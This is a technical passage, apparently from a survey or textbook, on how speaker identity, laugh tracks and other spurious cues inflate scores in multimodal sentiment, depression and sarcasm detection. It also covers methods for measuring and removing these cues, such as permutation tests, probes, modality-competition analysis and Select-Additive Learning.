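In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of having the same speakers in the training and test sets, using recordings of clinical interviews with 189 people. They set aside 38 speakers and used half of those speakers' segments as a fixed test set. They then compared two training sets of 5,117 segments each. One contained only segments from other people, while the other included 714 segments from the 38 test speakers. A fine-tuned version of the speech network wav2vec 2.0 detected depression with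 97.65% accuracy when its training set included the test speakers and 58.74% when it didn't.

Even a score of 58.74% may reflect very little skill. Another model in the same study scored exactly 54.76% with both training sets, and its F1 score matches what a model would get by always giving the same answer. Always giving that answer would therefore score about 55% on this test set. The best model on new speakers reached 70.31%.

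The effect is larger in these interviews than one would expect in sentiment analysis. Each participant gave one interview and has one diagnosis, so a model that recognises the voice, or even the sound of the session, can predict the label from that alone. In MOSI, the same speaker can praise the acting and then complain about the plot, so the label can change from one clip to the next.

### Does the difference between the splits measure identity?

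Little argues against treating the whole difference as inflation. If people differ widely, leaving someone out can remove a pattern the model needed to learn, so it fails on that person for lack of suitable training data. He adds that holding out one person at a time gives highly variable estimates. A subject-disjoint split also leaves other confounders in place. For example, if all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can still diagnose new people by age.

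Saeb and colleagues reply that the test should imitate the intended use. A clinic that diagnoses new patients doesn't have labelled recordings of them, so the error estimate should include any difficulty the model has with unfamiliar people. With a random split, they note, a model could diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. To predict a known patient's future, they and Varoquaux would instead train on that patient's earlier records and test on later ones.

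The speaker-disjoint score estimates how well the model will perform on new speakers, but Little is right that the difference between the two scores has more than one cause.

### A permutation test for identity

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, devised a test that measures how far recognising people can carry a classifier. It works as follows:

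1. Split the records at random into training and test sets, ignoring whom they came from.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that all of one person's records get the same new diagnosis in both sets.
3. Train a classifier on the training records with the shuffled diagnoses.
4. Score its predictions on the test records against the shuffled diagnoses.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times with the same split, and compare these scores with the score from the true diagnoses.

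Shuffling breaks the link between the recordings and the disease, but each person still has the same label in training and test. A classifier can then beat chance only by recognising people. Chaibub Neto and colleagues score it by the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient's record above a random healthy person's, which is 0.5 for guessing. If $A$ is the AUC with the true diagnoses and $A_k$ the AUC after shuffle $k$ of $K$, then

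$$p = \frac{\text{number of shuffles with } A_k \ge A}{K}$$

is the p-value for whether the classifier learned anything about the disease beyond identity.

They ran 1,000 shuffles on phone recordings from men with and without Parkinson's disease, matched by age. For the voices of 22 participants, the scores with shuffled diagnoses centred on an AUC of 0.95, and the score with the true diagnoses fell in the middle of them. The classifier was apparently recognising people and had learned little or nothing about the disease. For a finger-tapping task, also with 22 participants, the true score was in the upper tail, so that classifier had learned something about the disease as well. A score near the middle is weaker evidence than one in the tail, because a disease signal can raise the score only slightly when recognition alone gives 0.95.

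The shuffled scores fell as Chaibub Neto and colleagues included more people, up to 240 for voice. They expected this, since more people are harder to tell apart. But the larger groups also included people with as few as ten recordings, while everyone in the smallest group had at least 100, and a person is harder to recognize from fewer recordings.

*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* applied the test to children's movements and likewise found identity confounding under random splits. A classifier trained on the same data to identify the individual child was right every time.

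The test requires one label per person, so it can't be applied directly to MOSI. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest restricted permutations for people with several labels but leave them to future work. One could shuffle the labels among each speaker's own clips. This would preserve each speaker's share of positive clips but break the link between expression and sentiment, so any remaining accuracy above that of guessing the same label for every clip would come from the speakers' averages. This method would not detect a model that had learned the speakers' styles.

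### Reading identity from the representation

A probe is a small classifier that predicts the speaker from a trained model's representation. Researchers freeze the model, train the probe on some clips from each speaker and test it on other clips from the same speakers. If the probe is more accurate than chance, the representation contains information about the speaker's identity.

With 38 equally represented speakers, random guessing identifies the right one 2.6% of the time. But if each speaker has one of two diagnoses, a representation that contained only the correct diagnosis would raise that to 2 in 38, or 5.3%. In the depression study, one family of models identified speakers with 4.6% to 10.4% accuracy, so some of those results could come from the diagnosis alone.

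Finding a speaker's identity in a model's representation doesn't show that the model uses it. Yeh and colleagues identified speakers with 95.94% accuracy from wav2vec 2.0 with a frozen encoder, so the representation contained this information before any training on depression. The frozen version detected depression in familiar speakers with 76.75% accuracy. After fine-tuning, that accuracy rose to 97.65%, while speaker identification fell slightly to 90.95%. The frozen version therefore gained less from having heard a speaker before, even though its representation made speakers easier to identify. For similar reasons, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* argues that a successful probe isn't enough to show that a diagnostic model has learned to encode a characteristic such as race.

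A failed probe isn't conclusive either, since a more powerful classifier might find what a simple one missed.

Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, show that identity can be enough for a prediction without being its only basis. They trained a classifier to recognise 63 people from EEG, then looked up the diagnosis of the person it named. This separated depressed from healthy people perfectly. Identity alone could therefore explain why an ordinary depression classifier had an AUC of 0.9996 on a random split. However, that classifier still had an AUC of 0.939 on new people.

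Another approach is to examine the predictions. If $S$ is the speaker, a model that ignores identity should satisfy

$$\hat{y} \perp S \mid y,$$

meaning that its predictions for clips with the same label don't depend on who is speaking. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed a permutation test of this kind for any specified confounder. In models based on brain scans of 1,865 people, it revealed that established methods for removing confounding sometimes fail. Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient: a model could still change its prediction if the same words and expression came from someone else, with the changes cancelling out on average.

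### New people with familiar material

A test on new speakers can still contain the shortcuts a model learned in training. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, studied datasets in which everyone watches the same emotional videos and the video determines the label. A model can then predict the label by identifying the video from the brain signals. Holding out people doesn't prevent this because the new people watch the same videos.

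Xu and Plataniotis tested three published methods on held-out people, once with videos from the training set and once with unseen videos. Accuracy was between 2.17 and 44.43 points lower on the unseen videos. These are minimum estimates, because the methods' encoders had already processed every video in pretraining. Probes could identify the video in all cases, but their accuracy poorly predicted how much accuracy a method lost on unseen videos. For one method, probe accuracy stayed between 36% and 40% across three versions of the task, while the drop in the method's accuracy ranged from 12 to 26 points.

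Xu and Plataniotis also repeated the experiment with shuffled training labels, which should have reduced accuracy to 50% on a two-class task. Accuracy was instead between 54.7% and 61.7%. The published code keeps the version of the model that scores best on the test speakers during training, and this selection alone raised accuracy above 50%. They subtracted this effect from their estimates, but it would inflate the results of a paper that reports only the raw score on new speakers.

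Film reviews could have a similar problem. If two people review the same widely disliked film and only one of them is in the training set, a model can recognise the title in the other's review and predict a negative opinion. Under a speaker-disjoint split, that would count as success with a new speaker.

### Testing on another dataset

Testing on a second dataset usually removes these familiar clues, but so much else changes that a low score is hard to interpret. Cambria and colleagues trained a model on MOSI and tested it on MOUD. With all three modalities, its F1 score was 52.44, compared with 76.66 on new speakers within MOSI. Having the same speakers in the training and test sets had raised the score on MOSI by only about two points, so unfamiliar speakers are unlikely to account for most of the 24-point drop.

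The language and recording conditions changed along with the speakers, as in Wang and colleagues' test on the same two datasets. MOUD may also be a harder dataset, since a model trained on other MOUD speakers reached only 67.90. Cambria and colleagues blame the language for the poor results from words and voice. They wanted the second dataset to be in English but couldn't find a suitable one.

A high score on another dataset is more informative than a low one, because a rule that depends on particular people or cameras would probably have failed there. But the two datasets can share a bias, so a shortcut such as the one based on "movie" can work equally well on both.

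## Shortcuts through words, sounds and backgrounds

In a single-modality shortcut, a model guesses the label from a spurious cue in one channel, such as the word "movie" in the transcript, which it takes as a sign of a negative opinion. A cross-modal shortcut relies on a combination of cues from different channels, each of which may be useless on its own.

Some made-up counts show the difference. Suppose 100 clips divide evenly by whether the speaker says "movie" and whether the background is blue:

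| | Blue background | Other background |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker says "movie" | 22 of 25 positive | 3 of 25 positive |
| Speaker doesn't say it | 3 of 25 positive | 22 of 25 positive |

Half of the clips with "movie" are positive, and so are half of the clips with a blue background, so neither cue helps by itself. But a model that predicts "positive" whenever a clip has both cues or neither is right on 88 clips. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the text cue $C_T$, the video cue $C_V$ and the label $y$,

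$$I(C_T;y)=0,\qquad I(C_V;y)=0,\qquad I(C_T,C_V;y)\approx 0.47\text{ bits},$$

where 1 bit would settle the label completely.

Speaker identity can act as a shortcut through one modality or through a combination of them. A distinctive voice identifies a person from the audio alone. In other cases, dozens of reviewers may say "movie", dozens may sit in front of a blue wall and dozens may have a deep voice, but only one of them fits all three descriptions.

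Researchers can look for a single-modality shortcut by training a model on one channel. If it does nearly as well as the full model, that channel is sufficient, although its cues may be perfectly good ones. To find out whether a model uses combinations, one can remove them from its predictions, a kind of test mentioned by Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*. Let $f(t_j,v_k)$ be the model's output when it receives the text of clip $j$ with the video of clip $k$. After running all $n^2$ pairings, one replaces the prediction for clip $i$ with

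$$\tilde f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1n\sum_k f(t_i,v_k)+\frac1n\sum_j f(t_j,v_i)-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k).$$

This adds the average effect of the text to the average effect of the video and discards anything that depends on the pairing. For the rule in the table, $\tilde f$ is 0.5 for every clip, so accuracy falls from 88% to chance. Such a fall shows that the model combines modalities, which may be what it should do, since sarcasm often consists of flattering words in a flat tone.

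### Why training favours one modality

A small linear network shows how one modality can crowd out another. Let the words and the voice each supply a single number, $x_T$ and $x_A$, with an average of zero. Each number passes through two weights of its own before the network adds the results, which makes this a late-fusion model:

$$\hat y=u_Tw_T\,x_T+u_Aw_A\,x_A.$$

Write $k_T=u_Tw_T$ and $k_A=u_Aw_A$ for the total weight on each modality. If training reduces the squared error in very small steps, and both weights in a branch start at the same small value, the totals change over training time $\tau$ as

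$$\frac{dk_T}{d\tau}=2k_T\,(c_T-v_Tk_T-r\,k_A),\qquad \frac{dk_A}{d\tau}=2k_A\,(c_A-v_Ak_A-r\,k_T).$$

Here $c_T$ and $c_A$ are the averages of $x_Ty$ and $x_Ay$, which measure how closely each modality tracks the label. The averages of $x_T^2$ and $x_A^2$ are $v_T$ and $v_A$, and $r$ is the average of $x_Tx_A$, which measures how much the modalities overlap. Each bracket measures how closely a modality tracks the remaining error. The factor in front of the bracket makes a branch with a tiny weight learn slowly, however useful its input is.

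At the start, both weights are close to a tiny value $k_0$ and the brackets are close to $c_T$ and $c_A$, so the text weight grows as $k_0e^{2c_T\tau}$ and the voice weight as $k_0e^{2c_A\tau}$. If the words track the label more closely than the voice does, the text weight reaches a useful size first, at about $\tau_T=\ln(1/k_0)/(2c_T)$.

The text weight then settles at $c_T/v_T$, the best value for a model that ignores the voice. From this point the voice can only learn from the errors that the words leave behind, so its bracket shrinks from $c_A$ to $c_A-r\,c_T/v_T$. The voice weight still grows, but more slowly, and it reaches a useful size at a time $\tau_A$ given by

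$$\frac{\tau_A}{\tau_T}\approx 1+\frac{c_T-c_A}{c_A-r\,c_T/v_T}.$$

With $c_T=0.6$, $c_A=0.4$, $v_T=1$ and an overlap of $r=0.3$, the network takes about 1.9 times as long to learn to use the voice as it does to learn to use the words. With an overlap of $r=0.5$, it takes three times as long. Until it learns to use the voice, the network effectively uses only the words.

Earlier fusion shortens this phase. If both modalities share the last weight, so that $\hat y=u(w_Tx_T+w_Ax_A)$, the voice weight changes at the rate

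$$\frac{dw_A}{d\tau}=u\,(c_A-v_A\,u w_A-r\,u w_T).$$

The factor in front is now the shared weight $u$. Learning from the words has already made $u$ large, so the model starts learning from the voice as soon as it starts learning from the words.

In a large network the phase can become permanent. If the text branch has enough parameters to fit every training label, no error remains that using the voice could reduce, so the weight on the voice stops growing. The voice may then stay unused even if it would have helped on new clips. This is a realistic danger with MOSI, which has 1,284 training clips.

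The order of learning also depends on the scale of a modality's inputs, not only on how informative they are. Doubling every value of $x_A$ doubles $c_A$, so the model learns the voice sooner, even though the doubled values contain no new information. The equations also don't distinguish good cues from spurious ones. A link between "movie" and negative labels raises $c_T$ in the same way as a link between "great" and positive labels.

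Real networks are not linear and have far more inputs, so these formulas indicate the direction of an effect but don't predict training times. *Modality Competition* (2022) gives a more elaborate proof for classification, which tracks how strongly a network's neurons align with the useful features of each modality. The effect is now called modality competition, after the paper. A modality that gets ahead in joint training holds back the others, and a model trained on one modality can outperform one trained on several.

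### Greedy learning in an experiment

Wu and colleagues measured how much trained networks use each modality. Their networks have one branch per modality, with connections between the branches at several layers, and each branch makes a prediction. After training, they cut a branch off from the other modality by replacing the other modality's signal in the connections with its average over the training data. If branch 0 has accuracy $A(f_0)$ with the real signal and $A(f_0')$ without it, the conditional utilisation rate of modality 1 is

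$$u(m_1\mid m_0)=\frac{A(f_0)-A(f_0')}{A(f_0)}.$$

One network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and a depth camera relied almost entirely on depth. Its colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth signal, while its depth branch lost 1% without the colour signal.

A single network might favour a modality because of its random starting weights, so Wu and colleagues trained 60 gesture networks with various learning rates and starting weights. The difference between the two utilisation rates averaged about 0.4. It averaged about zero when they fed the same modality to both branches, so the preference must come from the modalities themselves. They attribute it to speed of learning, which they measured by comparing how fast training changed different parts of the network. The differences in speed had much the same distribution as the differences in utilisation rate.

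Wu and colleagues also trained networks on Colored-and-gray-MNIST, a synthetic dataset from 2019 in which the fast modality is misleading. Each example has a grey image and a coloured image of the same handwritten digit. The colour is strongly linked to the digit in the training examples but only weakly in the evaluation examples. A network trained on the grey images alone reached 99.14% accuracy, while one trained on both reached only 45.26%.

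They then changed the training procedure to give the slower modality extra steps whenever the learning speeds differed too much, and accuracy rose to 91.01%. The remaining loss in accuracy came from the coloured branch, whose predictions the network still averaged with those of the grey branch. The grey branch was right 99.16% of the time.

Joint training did not reduce accuracy on tasks without a planted false cue. The ordinary two-modality network was more accurate than the best single-modality network at recognising gestures (79.81% against 77.59%) and 3D objects (90.09% against 89.34%). Balancing the modalities' learning speeds added another 0.4 and 1.3 points, respectively. Greedy learning is therefore most harmful when the favoured modality contains a cue that later fails.

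In their networks for 3D objects, Wu and colleagues penalized large weights, a common precaution against overfitting. A stronger penalty made the networks use the modalities more unevenly. This fits the linear account, since penalizing weights makes it harder for a network to start learning from a slow modality.

Sentiment models gain little from the voice and face. In *PaSE*, He, Chen and colleagues compare the gains from adding both to text-only models on MOSI. F1 rose by between 0.6 and 2.3 points for four earlier models and by 4.02 for their own. They attribute the small gains to competition between modalities, but the gains would also be small if the voice and face added little information to the words. Their ablation suggests that competition is at least part of the explanation. Acc2 on MOSI fell from 86.40% to 83.65% when they removed the component that slows down the dominant modality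 and speeds up the weaker ones.

### Questions answered without looking at the picture

Visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, became the best-known case of a single-modality shortcut. Wu and colleagues recount that models ignored the image and used correlations between the wording of questions and their answers.

Suppose "tennis" is the answer to 60% of the training questions that begin "What sport". A model that always answers "tennis" to these questions gets 60% of them right without using the image. It would score about the same on a random test split, which has a similar proportion of tennis answers. VQA-CP (the CP stands for "changing priors"), a benchmark from 2018, rearranges existing questions so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If tennis were the answer to only 10% of these test questions,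 the same model would score 10%. However, a method could do well on VQA-CP by avoiding the common training answers, without making better use of the image.

Changing the answers to each type of question exposes rules based on the question alone. VQA-CE, a 2021 benchmark of counterexamples, also targets shortcuts that combine the question and the image. Its designers searched the training data for simple rules that link words in the question and objects in the image to an answer, then collected questions for which those rules give the wrong answer. One such rule might be to answer "surfing" when the question is "What is the man doing?" and the image contains a surfboard. This rule fails when the man is carrying the board to his car.

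A model that follows the surfboard rule uses the image, so it would pass any test of whether both modalities affect the answer. Balancing how fast it learns from each modality would not necessarily help. A model that combines modalities badly therefore needs a different remedy from one that ignores a modality.

### "Movie" and the blue background

Sentiment datasets contain spurious cues outside the text too. In *General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Sun, Ni and colleagues (2023) examined the most frequent words and visual attributes in MOSEI. They found that "movie" correlates with negative labels, as their 2022 paper had reported, and that a blue background correlates with positive ones. They therefore built several out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets, some of which change these correlations within one modality and others across modalities.

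Unlike a word, a background usually stays the same for a whole video, so a few cheerful people with blue walls can add dozens of positive clips to the count. The apparent link between blue walls and positive sentiment may really be with those speakers, as it was with the glasses in the example of Ana and Ben.

Sun, Ni and colleagues write that models trained on MOSEI tend to predict positive sentiment for clips with a blue background. A model can only do this if its input records the background. The Facet measurements in the standard pipeline describe facial muscles, so a model with no other visual input receives no direct information about the background. A network that processes whole frames does receive it. The shortcuts available to a model therefore depend on how researchers extract the features as well as on the clips.

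Genuine and spurious cues can also occur together so regularly that a model has no basis for telling them apart. Sun, Ni and colleagues give the example of smiles that mostly appear against yellow backgrounds and frowns that mostly appear against purple ones. The training data would then have few clips of smiles against purple, so the model would have little evidence of which cue matters.

In their earlier paper, Sun and colleagues divide the words' influence on a prediction into two effects. The direct effect runs from the text to the prediction and contains the shortcut. The indirect effect runs through the fused representation. They consider it more reliable because an excited tone and a smile can draw the model's attention to "great" and away from "movie". Their remedy is therefore to subtract the direct effect.

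The division works for shortcuts that use a single modality. In the made-up table at the start, however, the text has no direct effect, and the entire shortcut runs through the fused representation. Similarly, an excited tone could make a model rely more on the word "movie" if excited people who talked about movies happened to be negative in the training data.

### Sitcom characters, laugh tracks and emotion labels

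In *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) traced three misleading cues in the MUStARD++ dataset and removed them. Half of the clips in this dataset, created by Ray and colleagues, are sarcastic.

#### Characters

Some characters are sarcastic more often than others. A chi-square test of independence between character and sarcasm gave a statistic of 166.7 and a p-value of $3.89\times10^{-27}$. These values fit a table with 17 characters. If the table covered all 1,202 clips, a character's share of sarcastic lines typically differs from one half by about 18 percentage points, after allowing for chance. Guessing from the speaker alone would then be right on at most about two clips in three.

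This is better evidence of a link with the person than the corresponding test on MOSI, where most speakers appear in a single video. The characters in MUStARD++ recur over many episodes, so one bad day or one disliked film can't explain the result. But the collectors' choices also affected the result. Ray and colleagues found only 41 sarcastic clips in 53 episodes of the sitcom *Silicon Valley*, for example. They balanced the dataset with as many non-sarcastic clips as sarcastic ones, so a character's share of sarcasm depends partly on whose non-sarcastic lines they chose.

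#### Canned laughter

Sitcoms add recorded laughter after jokes. Wang and colleagues found that this laughter often follows the sarcastic lines in MUStARD++ and rarely follows the others, so a model can use it to detect sarcasm. If the laughter comes after the speaker has finished, the model can do this without using anything the speaker said or did.

#### Mismatched emotions

Each clip also has two emotion labels, one for the surface emotion and one for the underlying emotion. The two differ in 99% of sarcastic clips and match in 94.7% of the others. The phi coefficient between label mismatch and sarcasm is 0.94, where 1 is a perfect link between two yes-or-no variables. Calling a clip sarcastic when its labels differ and not sarcastic when they match would be right about 97% of the time, far more often than any model in the study.

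The annotation process partly created this link. Ray and colleagues assumed that the implied emotion in sarcasm must be the opposite of the expressed one, and they revised older labels to match. Earlier annotators had marked the underlying emotion as happy in 62 of the 345 sarcastic clips from the original MUStARD and as neutral in 90. After the revision, none of these clips had either label. The annotators also added the label "ridicule", which they gave to 89 of the same sarcastic clips and to none of the non-sarcastic ones. A model that learns these labels learns the annotators' theory of sarcasm, and it won't have the labels when it is applied to a new speaker.

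### What happened when the cues were removed

Wang and colleagues made a cleaned version called MUStARD++$^R$. They deleted the character and emotion labels and cut each clip to run from the first word to the last, which removes the laughter that follows the line. They then compared models on the two versions. The table's second column lists the cues each model had in the original data.

| Model | Cues available before cleaning | F1 before | F1 after |
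|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechPrompt v2 (speech only) | Laughter | 73.47 | 43.59 |
| TBJE (cross-modal attention) | Laughter, emotions | 71.82 | 68.75 |
| ITHP (two-layer bottleneck) | Laughter, character | 70.93 | 68.27 |
| Ray and colleagues' model | Laughter, character | 71.38 | 70.03 |
| SIB (bottleneck on each modality) | Laughter | 69.39 | 68.21 |
| DIB (bottleneck on pairs) | Laughter | 70.98 | 70.42 |
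| MCIB (Wang and colleagues' model) | Laughter | 76.85 | 75.64 |
| GPT-4o | Character | 71.74 | 75.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Character | 72.20 | 73.73 |

The speech model's drop in performance after cleaning is the clearest sign of a shortcut, but the F1 scores exaggerate it. The published figures are consistent with a model that detected 36 of 62 sarcastic clips before cleaning and 17 of 61 afterwards, with no false positives either time. Its accuracy fell from 78.33% to 63.03%. The paper describes its scores as weighted averages over both classes, but 73.47 and 43.59 are the F1 scores for the sarcastic class alone. The weighted scores would be about 77 and 58, a drop of about 20 points instead of 30.

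Cutting the clips removed laughter, but also other signals a human viewer would use, such as the pause, eye roll or blank expression that may follow a sarcastic line. The drop therefore reflects the loss of some real evidence as well as the loss of a shortcut. Laughter that overlaps the words presumably remains.

The fusion models lost only 0.6 to 3.1 points. Their audio also contained the laughter before cleaning, but all except MCIB scored below the speech model, so they evidently made little use of it. Small differences between the fusion models could be due to chance. The speech model's figures imply a test set of 120 clips, which gives an accuracy of 75% a standard error of about four points. Wang and colleagues averaged over five training runs, but that doesn't reduce the error from having so few clips.

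Character names didn't help consistently either. They raised the ABCA-IMI model's score from 70.90 to 75.20 but slightly lowered MCIB's, from 76.85 to 75.75. Similarly, Ray and colleagues found that a code for the speaker barely changed the best sarcasm score on MUStARD++.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, two large language models since replaced by newer ones, did better without the names. With names, their precision and recall correspond to each model wrongly labelling 59 ordinary lines sarcastic. Without names, GPT-4o mislabelled 49 and Gemini 42. GPT-4o also correctly identified one more sarcastic line without names, while Gemini identified six fewer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the names are noise that misleads the models. The drop in false positives suggests more specifically that a name such as Sheldon made the models more likely to label a line sarcastic, although GPT-4o's change of ten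 clips could partly be chance.

A bias towards one modality also appears inside large models. *Tri-PvP* (2026) reports that, in the two models examined, a simple classifier can usually detect this bias from the early layers.

### The conditional information bottleneck

MCIB, the model that scored highest on the cleaned data among the fusion models, tries to keep only what each modality adds to another. For a main modality $x_p$ and an auxiliary modality $x_a$, it learns a compressed representation $b$ of the main modality by solving

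$$\min\; I(x_p;b)-\lambda\,I(b;y\mid x_a).$$

The term $I(x_p;b)$ measures how much information $b$ retains about the main modality, and the training objective penalizes it. The term $I(b;y\mid x_a)$ measures how much $b$ adds to what the auxiliary modality already reveals about the label, and the objective rewards it. The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the penalty and the reward. If the words already show that a line is sarcastic, storing the same evidence again from the voice increases the penalty but not the reward.

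A network can't compute these quantities directly, so Wang and colleagues minimise a replacement for them:

$$\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2-1-\log\sigma_i^2\big)-\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log q\big(y\mid b^{(l)},x_a\big).$$

An encoder reads $x_p$ and produces a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$ for each of the $d$ dimensions of $b$. The model then draws $L$ random samples $b^{(l)}$ from this distribution. The first sum is zero if the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every clip, which would make $b$ pure noise. It rises as $b$ depends more on the input. In the second sum, $q$ is a network that predicts the label from a sample and the auxiliary modality. This sum is larger when $q$ gives the true label a high probability.

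MCIB has three such bottlenecks. Each modality is the main one in one bottleneck and the auxiliary one in another, and the model combines the three compressed representations to make its prediction. On the cleaned data, F1 was 70.98 with words alone and 75.64 with all three modalities. Reversing the main and auxiliary roles lowered the three-modality score to 74.03, and replacing the features aligned to individual words with coarser ones lowered it to 71.19. Much of the gain from the voice and face therefore depends on knowing how the speaker looked and sounded during each word.

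The bottleneck cannot identify shortcuts. Suppose laughter follows 90% of sarcastic lines and 10% of others, and the words carry no information about either. Recording whether there was laughter takes 1 bit and provides about 0.53 bits about the label, so storing it improves the objective whenever $\lambda$ is above roughly 1.9. The objective penalises information that is redundant or irrelevant in the training data, and a shortcut is neither. The objective therefore doesn't explain MCIB's small loss after cleaning.

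### What cleaning can and cannot fix

Removing a cue from the data works well when researchers know about the cue and can separate it from the evidence the model should use. A character label is in its own column, and a laugh track usually starts when the speaker stops, so either can be deleted while leaving most of the speaker's performance intact. Comparing the model's scores before and after the deletion gives an estimate of how much the cue contributed to them.

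But Wang and colleagues removed the characters' names and left their faces and voices. MCIB processes the video frames with ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, so it can still learn to tell the characters apart by face, clothes or living room. With video alone, it reached an F1 of 69.99 on the cleaned data. By the rough estimate above, a model could get about two in three right by knowing the character, which is close to that score. Faces also show sarcasm, so the similarity doesn't prove that MCIB recognises characters, but the claim that it doesn't rely on shortcuts remains unproven. A test on characters absent from the training data would be more informative.

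Shortcut words are similarly hard to remove. Deleting "movie" from MOSEI's transcripts would leave "film", "actor" and "sequel", which could each act as the same kind of shortcut. Deleting all of them would remove the subject of many reviews, and with it the context needed to tell whether "predictable" is a complaint. Choosing clips so that each word appears equally often with both labels would keep the transcripts intact, but this is impractical for thousands of words and impossible for every combination of words, voices and backgrounds. In the made-up table, "movie" and the blue background are already perfectly balanced individually.

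Some cues don't need to be removed from the data because they will also be present when the model is used. A model that finds sarcastic moments in sitcoms can rely on canned laughter, but a model that analyzes telephone complaints can't, because the calls have no laugh track.

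## Erasing identity from the representation

Deleting a character's name from a dataset is easy, but deleting the face and voice would also delete the evidence of what the character means. Several methods therefore leave the clips unchanged and try to remove identity from the representation. If the representation contained no information about the speaker, no classifier built on it could use the speaker as a shortcut.

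Wang and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind, Select-Additive Learning, in the 2016 paper that contains the glasses example. It adds random noise to the parts of the representation that reflect who is speaking, to make them less useful to the classifier.

### Select-Additive Learning step by step

The method starts with a network trained in the usual way, in which $g$ computes the representation from the features $X$ and $f$ predicts sentiment $y$ from it. The method also needs a one-hot table $Z$ with one row per clip and one column per speaker, where each row has a 1 in the speaker's column and 0 everywhere else. Wang and colleagues assume that identity affects only some dimensions of the representation, and they deal with these in two phases.

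The selection phase keeps $g$ fixed and trains a small network $h$, with parameters $\delta$, to predict the representation from identity alone:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac12\big(g(X;\theta)-h(Z;\delta)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1.$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the parameters. It pushes many parameters to exactly zero, so that $h$ responds only in the dimensions where identity matters most.

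The addition phase keeps $g$ and $h$ fixed and retrains the classifier $f$ with noise in those dimensions:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \tfrac12\big(y-f(g(X;\theta)+h(Z;\delta)\circ\epsilon;\ \phi)\big)^2,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,\sigma I).$$

Here $\circ$ means elementwise multiplication, and $\epsilon$ contains random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma$. A dimension in which $h$ is zero receives no noise. New speakers have no column in $Z$, so the trained model predicts from $g$ without noise.

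A linear version shows what the two phases do. Since $Z$ contains only the speaker's identity, $h$ gives the same output for all of a person's clips. If speaker $i$ has $n_i$ clips and their average in dimension $k$ is $\bar g_{ik}$, the best output is

$$h_{ik}=\operatorname{sign}(\bar g_{ik})\,\max\!\big(|\bar g_{ik}|-\lambda/n_i,\ 0\big),$$

which is the speaker's average moved towards zero, with small averages set to zero. If $f$ is linear too, with weight $w_k$ on dimension $k$, the average loss over the noise for one clip is

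$$\tfrac12\Big(y-\sum_k w_kg_k\Big)^2+\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\sum_k w_k^2h_{ik}^2.$$

The noise therefore penalizes the classifier's weights, most heavily on dimensions where speakers have large averages. If two dimensions predict sentiment equally well, retraining shifts weight to the one with the smaller averages.

The penalty is also somewhat imprecise, since its formula depends on how far a speaker's average is from zero, not on how far it is from other speakers' averages. A dimension with the same high average for everyone receives noise even though it can't identify anyone. A dimension that tracks sentiment correctly also receives noise if a speaker complains so much that their average is far from zero. And because $h$ receives only averages, the method is better suited to cues that never change, such as glasses, than to personal styles of expression, such as a grimace that comes and goes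 with the speaker's opinion.

### Results on new speakers and new datasets

Wang and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on MOSI clips from 62 speakers, leaving out neutral clips. They tested it on 546 clips from MOSI's other 31 speakers, 195 clips from an earlier YouTube dataset and 450 Spanish clips from MOUD. No test speaker appeared in training. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after Select-Additive Learning.

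| Modalities | MOSI | YouTube | MOUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 67.8 → 73.2 | 60.5 → 65.7 | 52.2 → 56.9 |
| Voice | 58.8 → 61.8 | 44.1 → 56.4 | 45.5 → 54.9 |
| Face | 57.2 → 63.6 | 49.2 → 54.9 | 55.5 → 54.8 |
| Words and voice | 68.7 → 72.5 | 64.2 → 65.2 | 51.5 → 57.4 |
| Words and face | 70.6 → 73.0 | 64.2 → 66.7 | 54.2 → 57.4 |
| Voice and face | 66.1 → 62.1 | 45.2 → 55.9 | 53.3 → 55.4 |
| All three | 71.5 → 73.0 | 61.1 → 66.7 | 53.1 → 57.4 |

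Accuracy rose in 19 of the 21 comparisons and fell in the other two, voice and face together on MOSI and the face alone on MOUD. Permutation tests on each dataset gave p-values of 0.037, 0.0003 and 0.0023, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

The individual gains are less certain. With all three modalities, the method got about 8 more clips right on MOSI, 11 more on YouTube and 19 more on MOUD. After treatment, text alone did slightly better on MOSI than all three modalities. On MOUD, three different combinations of modalities scored exactly 57.4%, which could happen if the model gave nearly every clip the same label.

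The experiments also don't establish that the gains came from reducing the influence of identity. Penalising weights often helps a network trained on so few clips, whatever the penalty targets. Wang and colleagues compared their method only with the original network. Testing a version with the same amount of noise in randomly chosen dimensions would have distinguished between the two explanations.

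They measured how clearly the representation groups the clips by dividing the distance between clusters by the distance within them. When they grouped clips by sentiment, this ratio rose by 44% for words, 15% for the voice and 72% for the face. When they grouped clips by speaker, it rose by 9%, 3% and 13%, so speakers were slightly easier to tell apart after treatment than before. The classifier learned to rely more on sentiment cues, but the identity information remained. The method could not have erased identity from the output of $g$, because $g$ stays fixed while $f$ is retrained. The measured representation therefore presumably comes from a later layer.

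### Training against a speaker classifier

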